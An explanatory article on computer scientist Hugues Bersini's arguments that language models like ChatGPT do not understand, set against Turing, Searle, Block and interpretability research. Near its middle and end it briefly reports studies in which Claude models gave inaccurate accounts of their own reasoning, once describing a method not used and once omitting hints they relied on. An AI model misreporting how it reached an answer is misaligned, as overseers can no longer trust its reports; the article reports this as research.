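# Hugues Bersini on ChatGPT, large language models and machine understanding

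## Who is Hugues Bersini, and what has he said about ChatGPT in public?

Hugues Bersini (born 1961) is a Belgian computer scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), where he and Marco Dorigo head the artificial intelligence laboratory, IRIDIA. He also writes about computing for general readers. In November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Since then, the public debate on AI has largely been about whether such systems understand anything, how much of the excitement about them is deserved, and what they will do to schools and jobs. Before he joined this debate, Bersini had worked on neural networks, mostly of other kinds, for more than thirty years, and had long been interested in a school of thought that ties thinking to having a body.

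### Career and books

Bersini earned a master's degree at ULB in 1983 and worked on a European research grant in Ispra, Italy, from 1984 to 1987. He finished a doctorate in engineering in 1989 with a thesis on cognitive modelling of people working with machines, *La modélisation cognitive dans l'étude des systèmes homme-machines*. He has taught at ULB since 1992 and is now a full professor. IRIDIA's *Biography Hugues Bersini* (copyright 2021) credits him with about 300 papers, on subjects from fuzzy control to computational chemistry.

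Much of Bersini's early work borrowed mechanisms from biology. The immune system learns to recognise pathogens it has not encountered before, without a central controller, and Bersini studied it for methods that engineers could use. The oldest papers in his entry on the bibliography site CSAuthors include "Hints for Adaptive Problem Solving Gleaned from Immune Networks" (1990) and a 1991 paper on immune recruitment as an evolutionary strategy.

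Bersini also worked on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples sets these weights, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rules. In the 1990s he worked on networks for controlling processes and on Hopfield networks. The units in a Hopfield network feed back on one another until the network settles into a stored pattern, though Bersini was most interested in cases where it became chaotic. He also co-organised three European workshops on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2016 and 2017 he published on recommendation with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. These networks predict a customer's next choice from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

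Bersini has complained publicly about opaque AI, and the same concern appears in his early and recent research. A 1993 paper on neural control has the subtitle "How Black Box and Simple can it be", and a 2023 paper is about face verification that a person can follow and check.

Bersini's philosophical influence is Francisco Varela (1946–2001), a Chilean biologist whom IRIDIA names as one of his main scientific inspirations and to whom he has organised several tributes. Varela held that cognition is something a living body does in coping with its surroundings, and that meaning arises in that activity. He rejected the view that the mind manipulates internal symbols standing for an outside world. A 1990 paper by Bersini is titled "One Step in the Counter-Representationalist Direction", and a later one argues that emergent phenomena belong only to biology. Anyone who starts from Varela's view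 will be hard to persuade that a system trained only on text understands what the text is about.

Bersini helped create FARI, a Brussels institute that applies AI to public goods such as transport, epidemics, the energy transition, and access to jobs and schools, and is its lead scientific advisor on the ULB side, according to FARI's *Hugues Bersini*. ActuIA, a French trade publication, reported the institute's launch by ULB and its Dutch-speaking counterpart, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in March 2021. Bersini also consults for companies, and research at IRIDIA has led to several spin-offs.

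His books fall into programming textbooks, essays and fiction. The main titles, with dates from the French national library's page, BnF's *Hugues Bersini*, except for the last, are:

- *L'orienté objet* (2002), a course in object-oriented programming
- *Les fondements de l'informatique* (2004), an introduction to computing "from the bit to the Internet"
- *Des réseaux et des sciences* (2005), on networks in biology, computing and sociology
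- *De l'intelligence humaine à l'intelligence artificielle* (2006)
- *Qu'est-ce que l'émergence ?* (2007)
- *Informatique et cinéma* (2009)
- *Haro sur la compétition* (2010), an essay on competition
- *Le tamagotchi de Mme Yen* (2012), a collection of stories
- *Le dernier fado de l'androïde* (2013)
- *Big brother is driving you* (2018), on the society to come
- *Algocratie* (2023), on whether to hand power to algorithms, with a preface by the French digital entrepreneur Gilles Babinet

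### How a language model works

Most of the disagreement over machine understanding is about what a language model does when it produces a sentence, so that mechanism needs to be explained first.

All machine learning of this kind uses programs that modify themselves until they give the expected result on reference data. *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT* (2023), an opinion piece in the Swiss daily Le Temps, illustrates this with chest X-rays. Engineers train a program on images from patients whose Covid diagnosis is already known from tests, and the program then predicts the diagnosis for new images. For a language model, the correct answers are already in the text. The network predicts the next word of any document without seeing it, and the prediction is then compared with the actual word.

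The units are tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and so on; the vertical bar means "given". Take the sentence "The cat sleeps." and split it into four tokens, counting the full stop. With invented numbers, suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening, "cat" 0.02 after "The", "sleeps" 0.10 after "The cat", and the full stop 0.40 after "The cat sleeps". Then

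0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.00004,

or one chance in 25,000. Put "evaporates" in place of "sleeps", with a probability of 0.0001, leave the other numbers alone, and the sentence becomes a thousand times less likely.

In the training text, the next word is "sleeps", but the model had assigned that token a probability of only 0.10. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this number, about 2.3. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If "sleeps" later gets 0.20, the penalty falls to about 1.6. The first stage of training, called pretraining, consists entirely of repeating these corrections over enormous quantities of text.

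To write, the model uses the same calculation to get the probabilities for the next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

The network must use context to predict well. Bruno De Lièvre of the University of Mons illustrates this in teaching slides on AI in higher education with the French word *avocat*, which means either "lawyer" or "avocado" and which nobody can translate without the words around it (De Lièvre, 2024). Current models handle this with the transformer architecture. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other tokens it has processed and mixes information from them accordingly.

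The model also could not work by looking sentences up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nearly all of them have never occurred. The weights therefore have to encode regularities that carry over to sequences that were not in the training data. The formula does not settle whether such regularities ever amount to understanding.

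A model fresh from pretraining makes a poor conversation partner. Given "What is the capital of Belgium?" it may well continue with "What is the capital of Denmark?", since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. ChatGPT's developers therefore added training on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that reproduces their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

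1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The developers then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained version. This makes the system helpful and polite. It also builds in a weakness, because the score tracks what evaluators liked, and people sometimes like a confident mistake.

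More recent models go through a further stage of training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 eight times and three of the attempts end in 408. The checker gives those three a reward of one and the other five zero, and the training procedure makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody needs to have written those steps down before. In this stage, a model can learn methods that were rare in its training text or that succeed more reliably than the average human example.

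The model still produces one token at a time throughout, and the product formula still holds, but the meaning of the probabilities changes. After pretraining, they estimate how a human text would continue, and the later stages make them also reflect what the evaluators liked and what passed the tests. Calling such a system a next-word predictor describes its output accurately but leaves out a good part of its training.

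### The public record since 2022

The earliest dated item is Bersini's lecture *Algocratie* (2023), which he gave at the Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P) in Morocco on 22 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. In the 46-minute recording, he discusses how algorithms influence society, and in particular how those that advise people differ from those that constrain them.

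De Boeck supérieur, in Louvain-la-Neuve, published the book of the same name that year. Bersini had already presented its theme, government by algorithm, in slides for a Senate audience in September 2018. The slides, *La gouvernance algorithmique* (2018), list optimised public transport, energy use and predictive policing among the tasks of a benevolent "big brother". Because Bersini had joined this debate well before language models became news, the date of *Algocratie* alone does not make it a response to ChatGPT.

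The fullest text that is free to read is Bersini's *Retour vers demain*, a nine-page summary of a lecture series for the French firm TGS France. It covers the Turing test, the nature of machine understanding and the uses of AI. The heading gives days and cities (Lille on 16 May, Nantes on 23 May, Le Havre on 30 May, Angers on 13 June) but no year. TGS France hosts the document at a web address dated November 2023, so the lectures were most likely in spring 2023, though 2022 would also fit. Bersini discusses dialogue software and deep learning but never names ChatGPT. That would be a strange omission in spring 2023, when the chatbot was widely covered in the press, and he may have reused older material. It is reasonable to apply his arguments to ChatGPT, but readers should know that he does not do so himself in this text.

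In March 2024 Bersini was the first of six speakers at a Fondation d'Arenberg seminar. The political scientist Nathan Flore opened the afternoon and, in his introduction, gave Bersini's subject as "neural AI" (Flore, 2024). Another speaker, Florian Jacques, was to discuss law students' use of ChatGPT. Flore's text only announces the talks, so it doesn't show what Bersini said.

In its opinion pages of 5 October 2024, Le Monde published the one item with ChatGPT in its title. The headline is a question: will we put up with an endless rise in ChatGPT's IQ at the expense of our own? The attribution to Bersini is indirect and rests on De Lièvre's slides of 5 December 2024, two of which put the label "Bersini, 2024" beside the link to the article. A mistake is possible, but the repetition makes it unlikely.

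Bersini has also helped measure what language models are good for. In January 2025 Seorin Kim, Julien Baudru, Wouter Ryckbosch, Bersini and Vincent Ginis released *Early evidence of how LLMs outperform traditional systems on OCR/HTR tasks*, a research paper on turning images of printed or handwritten historical records into searchable text. The paper reports early evidence that language models did better than the older, specialised software.

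Two other items are only loosely related to the subject. FARI lists a panel discussion on AI and art among the events related to Bersini, without giving the year. A bookseller's advance notice announced that the Académie royale de Belgique would publish *Identités* on 22 January 2026. The book uses biology and computing to examine the idea of identity, and the notice doesn't mention language models.

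This list of lectures and writings contains no interviews or broadcasts. Bersini addresses the general public often, so the list is probably incomplete. Searches for his name in Le Soir, La Libre Belgique, Daily Science and the broadcaster RTBF found nothing, but a single search per outlet can easily miss an article, many newspaper articles are behind paywalls, and radio produces little searchable text. The list does not cover L'Echo or Le Vif. Bersini may well have discussed ChatGPT by name, and at length, in any of these outlets.

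## Why does Bersini hold that such systems do not understand?

In the first four pages of *Retour vers demain*, Bersini argues that a program can talk like a person by means so crude that nobody who saw them would say it understands. He starts with Alan Turing's test, moves on to an imaginary program that looks up its replies and a real chatbot of the 1960s, and ends with John Searle's Chinese room. He doesn't name ChatGPT, but he aims the argument at programs that, like ChatGPT, hold conversations, translate, summarise and write poems.

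### A test of performance

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed a test instead. In Bersini's wording, a computer deserves to be called intelligent if it can pass for a human in a conversation through a screen. Bersini thinks the screen was a far-sighted choice because the machine does not have to look human. But he objects that Turing described a performance and passed over how a machine might achieve it, when there are several ways to do so, some of them stupid.

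Turing anticipated part of this. His paper is mostly about thinking and only a little about feeling. Forbes (2025) counts 67 uses of "think" and related words, and seven of "consciousness". But Turing does answer the neurologist Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, nobody could be sure that other people think either. In practice we judge by asking questions, and if the writer of a sonnet can explain why "a spring day" would spoil a line about "a summer's day", we accept that the writer understands the line. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about other minds, but it works less well against Bersini, because engineers can study a machine's method directly instead of relying on conversation alone.

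Language models now pass the Turing test. *Passing the Turing Test* (2025) cites a trial by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side and then said which was the person, so guessing would give 50%. The model scored 73% when it was instructed to play a particular kind of human character, and 36% without that instruction. The instruction roughly doubled the score without improving the model's grasp of English, which supports Bersini's point that the test measures how well a program puts on an act.

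The test he describes has only two players, the judge and the hidden partner. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, the philosopher Marco Giunti (2025) argues that both this format and the three-player one are valid, in reply to a paper that concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails. The choice of format matters less for GPT-4.5, which passed the three-player test, where the judge compares it with a real person.

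### A program that looks up its replies

Bersini argues that a good performance may prove little. He asks his audience to imagine a server that holds every conversation anyone has ever had on WhatsApp, Messenger, text message and social networks. A program receives a message, searches the server for it, and sends back the most common reply. "How are you?" gets "Not bad, and you?" An invitation to the cinema gets "Good idea, which film?" Bersini asks his audience whether they would really call this program intelligent, even if it fooled them.

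Most people would say no, and the program probably couldn't fool anyone for long. Bersini concedes that "What day is it?" would expose it, but a bigger problem is that it reacts to one message at a time. If someone writes "And the other one?", the right answer depends on what came before, so the most common reply in the store will usually be wrong. The program would have to search for the whole conversation so far, and the store is far too small for that. If eight billion people each sent a hundred messages a day for eighty years, they would produce about 2 × 10¹⁶ messages. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token texts. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ of them made sense, that would leave 10³⁴ sensible texts, of which the store could hold at most one in 4 × 10¹⁷. Bersini assumes that every piece of dialogue would turn up many times, but this is true of little besides greetings.

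The American philosopher Ned Block described a version without this defect in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block's machine stores every sensible conversation of a fixed length, say an hour, written in advance by a team of programmers. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. It therefore passes any test of that length. Yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, not on the behaviour alone.

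Block knew that nobody could build such a machine but held that this didn't matter, because a definition of intelligence has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber disagreed about what follows in practice, arguing in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that even a fairly short conversation would require more storage than the universe could provide. A machine of ordinary size that passes the Turing test must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. Shieber's point seems right, and it limits what we can learn from Bersini's example about any existing program.

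It limits what we can learn about language models from the example. In the magazine Nota (2023), the computer scientist François Fleuret describes the simplest statistical table of language, with 100,000 words along each side and, in each cell, the probability that one word follows another. Its ten billion cells would fit inside ChatGPT, which apparently has 175 billion adjustable numbers. But a table that takes the two preceding words into account needs 10¹⁵ cells, about 5,700 times as many as the model has numbers. ChatGPT takes far more than two words into account, so it cannot store such a table and has to generalise.

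By Block's own standard, the count of sequences doesn't settle whether that is understanding. A weather program also generalises to mornings that weren't in its data, and nobody thinks it understands rain. But the count does mean we can't conclude that a language model is stupid just because a table is.

### ELIZA and the parrot

Bersini's next example, ELIZA, was a real program, published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its best-known version, it played a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence at that point, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and put the pieces into a stock phrase. "My brother ignores me" could become "Why do you say your brother ignores you?" If it found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on." Weizenbaum chose a therapist because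 a therapist can credibly pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

According to Bersini, ELIZA's few hundred lines of code convinced most patients that they were dealing with a real therapist. This is a stronger claim than Weizenbaum made. The users were mostly people around the laboratory, and he wrote only that some of them were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described the incident that disturbed him most. His secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. She can't have mistaken it for a person. People open up to a program and credit it with sympathy even when they know what it is, so their reactions are poor evidence of what goes on inside it.

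Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA. Judges comparing it with a real person chose it as the human 23% of the time, which is remarkable for a program nearly sixty years old but well below GPT-4.5's score. Bersini says that ELIZA succeeded only in the rather special circumstances of the psychologist's office. A trick that works on some people in a setting chosen to suit it does not explain performances that remain convincing in open conversation.

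Bersini concludes from ELIZA that very stupid software can bluff us about its supposed intelligence or creativity. He includes much of today's AI, above all deep learning (neural networks with many layers, the family to which language models belong), which he calls an "obese parrot, obsessed with plagiarism". The phrase recalls the "stochastic parrot" of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper argues that a language model strings words together according to how they usually combine, without any reference to meaning, whereas Bersini criticizes excess and copying.

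To measure copying, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and counted how often the models continued them word for word. They estimated that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the data. Bersini's word "plagiarism" therefore has some basis, especially where the copied text belongs to someone. But like the table of conversations, it fails as a general account of how these models write, because most of what they produce is not in their training data to be copied.

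### The Chinese room

The last step in Bersini's argument is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980 in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. In Bersini's retelling, you are imprisoned while travelling in China and can't read Chinese. The prisoner in the next cell slips messages under the door, and you have an enormous manual with Chinese expressions on the left-hand pages and the correct replies on the facing pages. You look up each message, copy out the reply and push it back. Your neighbour has no doubt that you speak Chinese. Bersini says that if you would claim to understand Chinese, you must also grant that today's programs understand what they are talking about.

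Bersini attributes the most sweeping statements in this passage to Searle. According to Bersini, Searle says that programs only ever turn the pages of a huge manual, and that this has nothing to do with the feeling of understanding as we experience it. Speaking for himself, Bersini says that the thought experiment is still relevant, and that Weizenbaum and Searle both showed that "stupid" algorithms can produce very sophisticated behaviour. He evidently doesn't think that present programs understand, but nothing in the lecture commits him to Searle's stronger position that no program could ever understand merely by being a program.

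Bersini also changes Searle's story by giving the person in the room a manual with messages on the left and replies on the right. This is Block's table, which the arithmetic above rules out. In Searle's original, the person receives three batches of Chinese writing, which people outside call a script, a story and questions about the story, along with rules in English for relating the symbols to one another. Searle was criticising programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. But the rules could be any program, including a language model. A model with 175 billion weights needs roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Someone doing one of these per second with pencil and paper would need about 11,000 years per token, and would know no more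 Chinese at the end. The discovery that language models generalise therefore defeats Bersini's version of the argument but not Searle's.

Other critics of the argument give the "systems reply", which Searle discusses in the 1980 paper. They hold that the whole system of person, rules, paper and stored symbols understands Chinese, and that the person is only one component, like a single part of a brain. Searle answers that the person could memorise all of it and do the calculations in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say this doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher David Cole argued in 1991 that running the program might create a second mind, one that understands Chinese, in the same head as a person who doesn't. The person's failure to notice it wouldn't be evidence against it, since people notice very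 little of what their brains do. Searle found this absurd but had no argument that would persuade someone who didn't, and the dispute has progressed little since.

Defenders of the "robot reply" accept that shuffling symbols is not enough and propose connecting the computer to the world. They argue that if the computer is put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols will stand for things that the robot sees and handles. Searle answers that they have already given up the idea that a program alone is sufficient. He then imagines the room, with the person still in it, inside the robot's head. Some of the incoming symbols now come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones move the motors, but the person doesn't know this and sees only more Chinese.

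This exchange matters to Bersini because he presents Searle as tracing understanding to our experience of the things we talk about and to having a body and a place in the world. In 1980, however, Searle attributed understanding to the brain's "causal powers", which the teaching summary *La Chinese Room à l'ère des Large Language Models* (2025) explains as biological properties such as the electrochemical activity of neurons. The emphasis on body and world is closer to Francisco Varela, who inspired Bersini, and to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whom Bersini mentions a page later. The difference matters in practice. If meaning comes from dealing with things, a robot that learns by seeing and handling them might one day understand, but Searle said it would not.

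The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends a position close to the one Bersini attributes to Searle. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad argues that words are grounded, and so have meaning, when a system can pick out and act on the things they name, or can define them through other words that are grounded. A language model passes the written test by what Harnad calls "cheating", using an immense body of text by people whose words were already grounded. Harnad is replying to a paper by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, and agrees with them that the models lack genuine grounding. On this view, a model that has read everything about strawberries lacks something a child gets from picking one, and a robot's senses and movements would help supply it.

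### Inside the networks

Later in the lecture, Bersini says he expects that people will eventually understand these large networks better and discover new objects of science in them. Researchers have since begun this work, known as interpretability, by studying the inside of trained networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Their research provides evidence about the processing itself, which Block's argument requires.

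In one of the cleanest experiments, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games of Othello. The lists contained only the names of squares, and the network was given neither a board nor the rules. After training, about one in 10,000 of the moves it proposed was illegal. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the network still did almost as well on those games, so it was not remembering them. They then trained a second network to read the state of each square from the first one's internal activity. Its error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the activity came from an untrained network. Finally, they altered the internal activity as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's next moves changed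 to fit the altered board, which showed that it had built a representation of the position and was using it.

Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and such tidy results don't always carry over to larger domains. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by those turns, it contained streets that don't exist. Unexpected detours also badly disrupted the networks' route-finding. Bersini warns about this kind of case, in which good predictions conceal a poor map.

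Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of units called features that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

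The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had combined two facts, though the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating in parallel. In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a program that outputs one token at a time can still prepare the end of a line in advance and write towards it.

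The arithmetic results are more mixed. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. It used features that behave like entries in a small memorised table, for example that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. So there is some look-up inside a language model, at the scale of single digits. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it understands.

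Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. The examples they published are the successes. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though other groups have applied similar methods to open models.

How much this evidence counts against Bersini depends on what he means by understanding. If he means having an internal model of the subject and reasoning with it, the Othello board and the Texas features are direct evidence that networks sometimes understand, and the taxi map shows that they sometimes only seem to. If he means grounding, the couplet experiment does not show it. The features for "rabbit" connect the word to rhymes and to other words, but nothing in the experiment connects it to an animal. Many current models also process images, which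 gives them some link to how rabbits look but still falls short of the seeing and handling that Harnad asks for.

The experiments have no bearing on whether following a sentence feels like anything to the model. Bersini stresses this lived understanding when he explains Searle, who would have dismissed every feature in Haiku as more symbols in the Chinese room. Bersini makes a different charge with his examples of ELIZA and the look-up program, that the methods are stupid, and the evidence from inside the networks counts against that charge.

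## What does Bersini think today's AI can and cannot do?

Bersini's low opinion of the methods behind fluent programs is part of a wider view of AI that he was already presenting five years before ChatGPT. He divides the field into "unconscious" and "conscious" AI, according to how a program gets its results. He doesn't use the terms to claim that any machine feels or is aware of anything.

### Unconscious and conscious AI

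In *Retour vers demain*, Bersini defines unconscious AI as AI that works without explicit human expertise. Nobody writes rules for it or divides the task into simpler parts. The program learns from vast numbers of things people have done, or by trial and error, and becomes harder to understand as it grows. ChatGPT is unconscious AI by this definition. In conscious AI, the older kind, programmers break a task into steps and put human knowledge into each one, so a person can still largely follow what the program does.

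Bersini (2017), in *The two AI*, a set of slides for a Belnet event, starts by using tic-tac-toe to contrast a conscious program, which "thinks and understands", with an unconscious one, which "learns and performs". The conscious program might contain the rule that if the opponent has two marks in a line and the third square is free, the program must take that square. The unconscious program could play thousands of games, learn only whether it won or lost each one, and come to favour the moves that preceded wins. It would end up blocking the line too, but a reader of its code wouldn't find the rule there.

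For the self-driving car, Bersini uses control theory. The car's state x changes according to dx/dt = F(x, u), where u is the controls, such as steering and braking. An engineer looks for the controls that minimize the total cost over time. The result is a formula, u* = K(x, t), that converts the present state directly into an action. These equations appear under the label "learns and performs", presumably because the car reacts without reasoning about the road. Yet F describes the car's mechanics, and a person may well have written it down, so the line between the two kinds is less sharp than the labels make it seem.

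Bersini's translation example is a joke. "Après ce plat de fayots, mon arrière-train sifflera trois fois" plays on *Le train sifflera trois fois*, the French title of the western *High Noon*, but a machine-learning translator renders it as a flat statement about beans and whistling hindquarters. Bersini uses a grammatical diagram of the French sentence to illustrate AI that understands. But the diagram only sorts the words into adjective, noun group and verb. To understand the joke, a program would also need to know the film, and it couldn't get that knowledge from rules of grammar.

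Bersini compares the two kinds of AI to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when a practised driver brakes, while System 2 is slow and laborious, as when a driver works out a route through an unfamiliar town. Drawing on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, Bersini adds that people switch to slow thinking when a habit breaks down, a subject he published on in 1990. His slides list several kinds of breakdown, including a choice of paths, an obstacle, a failed expectation and a complete surprise.

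Bersini finds it paradoxical that people become more deliberate when faced with something new or complicated, whereas AI engineers give up on explicit reasoning and collect more data. He also says that unconscious AI no longer questions its own behaviour or asks people for help.

This last claim is out of date. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on problems with checkable answers. The model began to write longer solutions, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. A system that is unconscious in Bersini's sense had learned something that looks a lot like System 2. It still doesn't qualify as conscious AI, because the steps a person reads may not be the ones that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen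 and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time.

### Prediction without explanation

Bersini's main complaint about unconscious AI is that it predicts without explaining. He imagines a physicist whose only contribution is to fill the world with very precise cameras and record everything. A deep network learns from the images recorded so far to predict the next ones. It might do this superbly, he says, but physicists would understand the world no better.

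He attributes the complaint mostly to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky had used nearly the same example in a 2012 interview with The Atlantic, that of somebody replacing the physics department with endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. Bersini himself says that linguists are right to regret translation software that ignores how people translate, and he finds its results dry and without nuance. He does not object to such methods in board games.

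What would the physicist be missing? Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Double the distance and the force falls to a quarter. The law covers the Moon and a falling apple alike, and it also covers a solar system with two suns that no camera has ever filmed. A network that has learned only from our sky may have no basis for an answer there.

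Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, defended statistical models in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He argued that science has always involved gathering facts as well as framing theories, and that a model's success in practice is evidence, though not proof, that it has captured something real. People can study where a model succeeds and fails, even if they can't read a billion parameters one by one. He also doubted that language has short laws to discover. English-speaking children learn "I before E except after C", yet in a trillion words of text Norvig found that CIE, as in "science" and "species", is more common than CEI.

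Bersini accepts that programs do better to learn rules that are statistical or have very complicated conditions, such as the agreement of the French past participle. He objects to making a network relearn rules that people can already state simply.

Weather forecasters have come close to building the physicist's machine. Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of weather data without giving it the equations of the atmosphere. In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), they report that it beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast still depended a good deal on physics, because its training data came from a procedure that uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations.

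Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested the physicist's case directly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on many simulated solar systems that obey Newton's law, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. A network that had already been using forces should have learned this quickly, but this one got the forces wrong. The researchers also ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its answers. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits and little else, as Bersini's example would lead one to expect.

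### Rules built into networks

Machine learning can find the law with a different design. For *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the network, and also worked out the masses of these bodies. They had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction.

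This is the remedy that Bersini proposes. He asks why a network that predicts a current should have to relearn Ohm's law, which states that current equals voltage divided by resistance. Twelve volts across 100 ohms should give 0.12 amperes. Suppose the component warms up and the real current is 0.117. An engineer can write the prediction as

I = V / R + n(V, R),

where n is the network's contribution. The network then has to learn only the deviation, here −0.003 amperes, and where measurements are scarce the law still supplies most of the answer. Bersini says that networks will predict such deviations better if engineers install the known laws in their connections by hand.

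He adds that engineers already do some of this in convolutional networks, which process images, and that it is wrong to treat these networks as simple black boxes. The designers make the same small filters scan every part of the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. But in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2021), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers without most of this built-in structure did worse than convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million images, but as well or better after training on 300 million. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods with more computing power usually overtake hand-built knowledge in AI.

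Bersini's advice is therefore strongest where data are scarce or a prediction has to hold outside the range of past measurements. It is weaker for language models, which don't have to rediscover Ohm's law from meter readings because the textbooks in their training data state it.

The black box is also a concern outside linguistics. The mathematician Mickael Randour of the University of Mons wants medical AI to explain its diagnoses, so that doctors can check the logic and inform their patients. He says so in Ruidant (2023), *Fascinante, l'IA va bouleverser la recherche et la société !*, an article in the magazine of Belgium's research fund. Bersini made a similar demand at the end of his 2017 slides, where he wrote that responsibility requires that people can open the box and understand why and how it decides.

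Bersini warns that when a system learns from raw data, the programmer's prejudices usually just move into the data, where they are harder to notice. Student reports on FARI's September 2023 conference give two examples (FARI, 2023). Systems that detect skin cancer may discriminate because of the ethnic make-up of the images they learned from, and a model asked to predict the next American president would probably predict a man, since every president so far has been one.

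Programmers still influence the results, though. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined American software that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias came from the decision to predict costs, and the cost records themselves may have been accurate.

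### Hype, superintelligence and the pause letter

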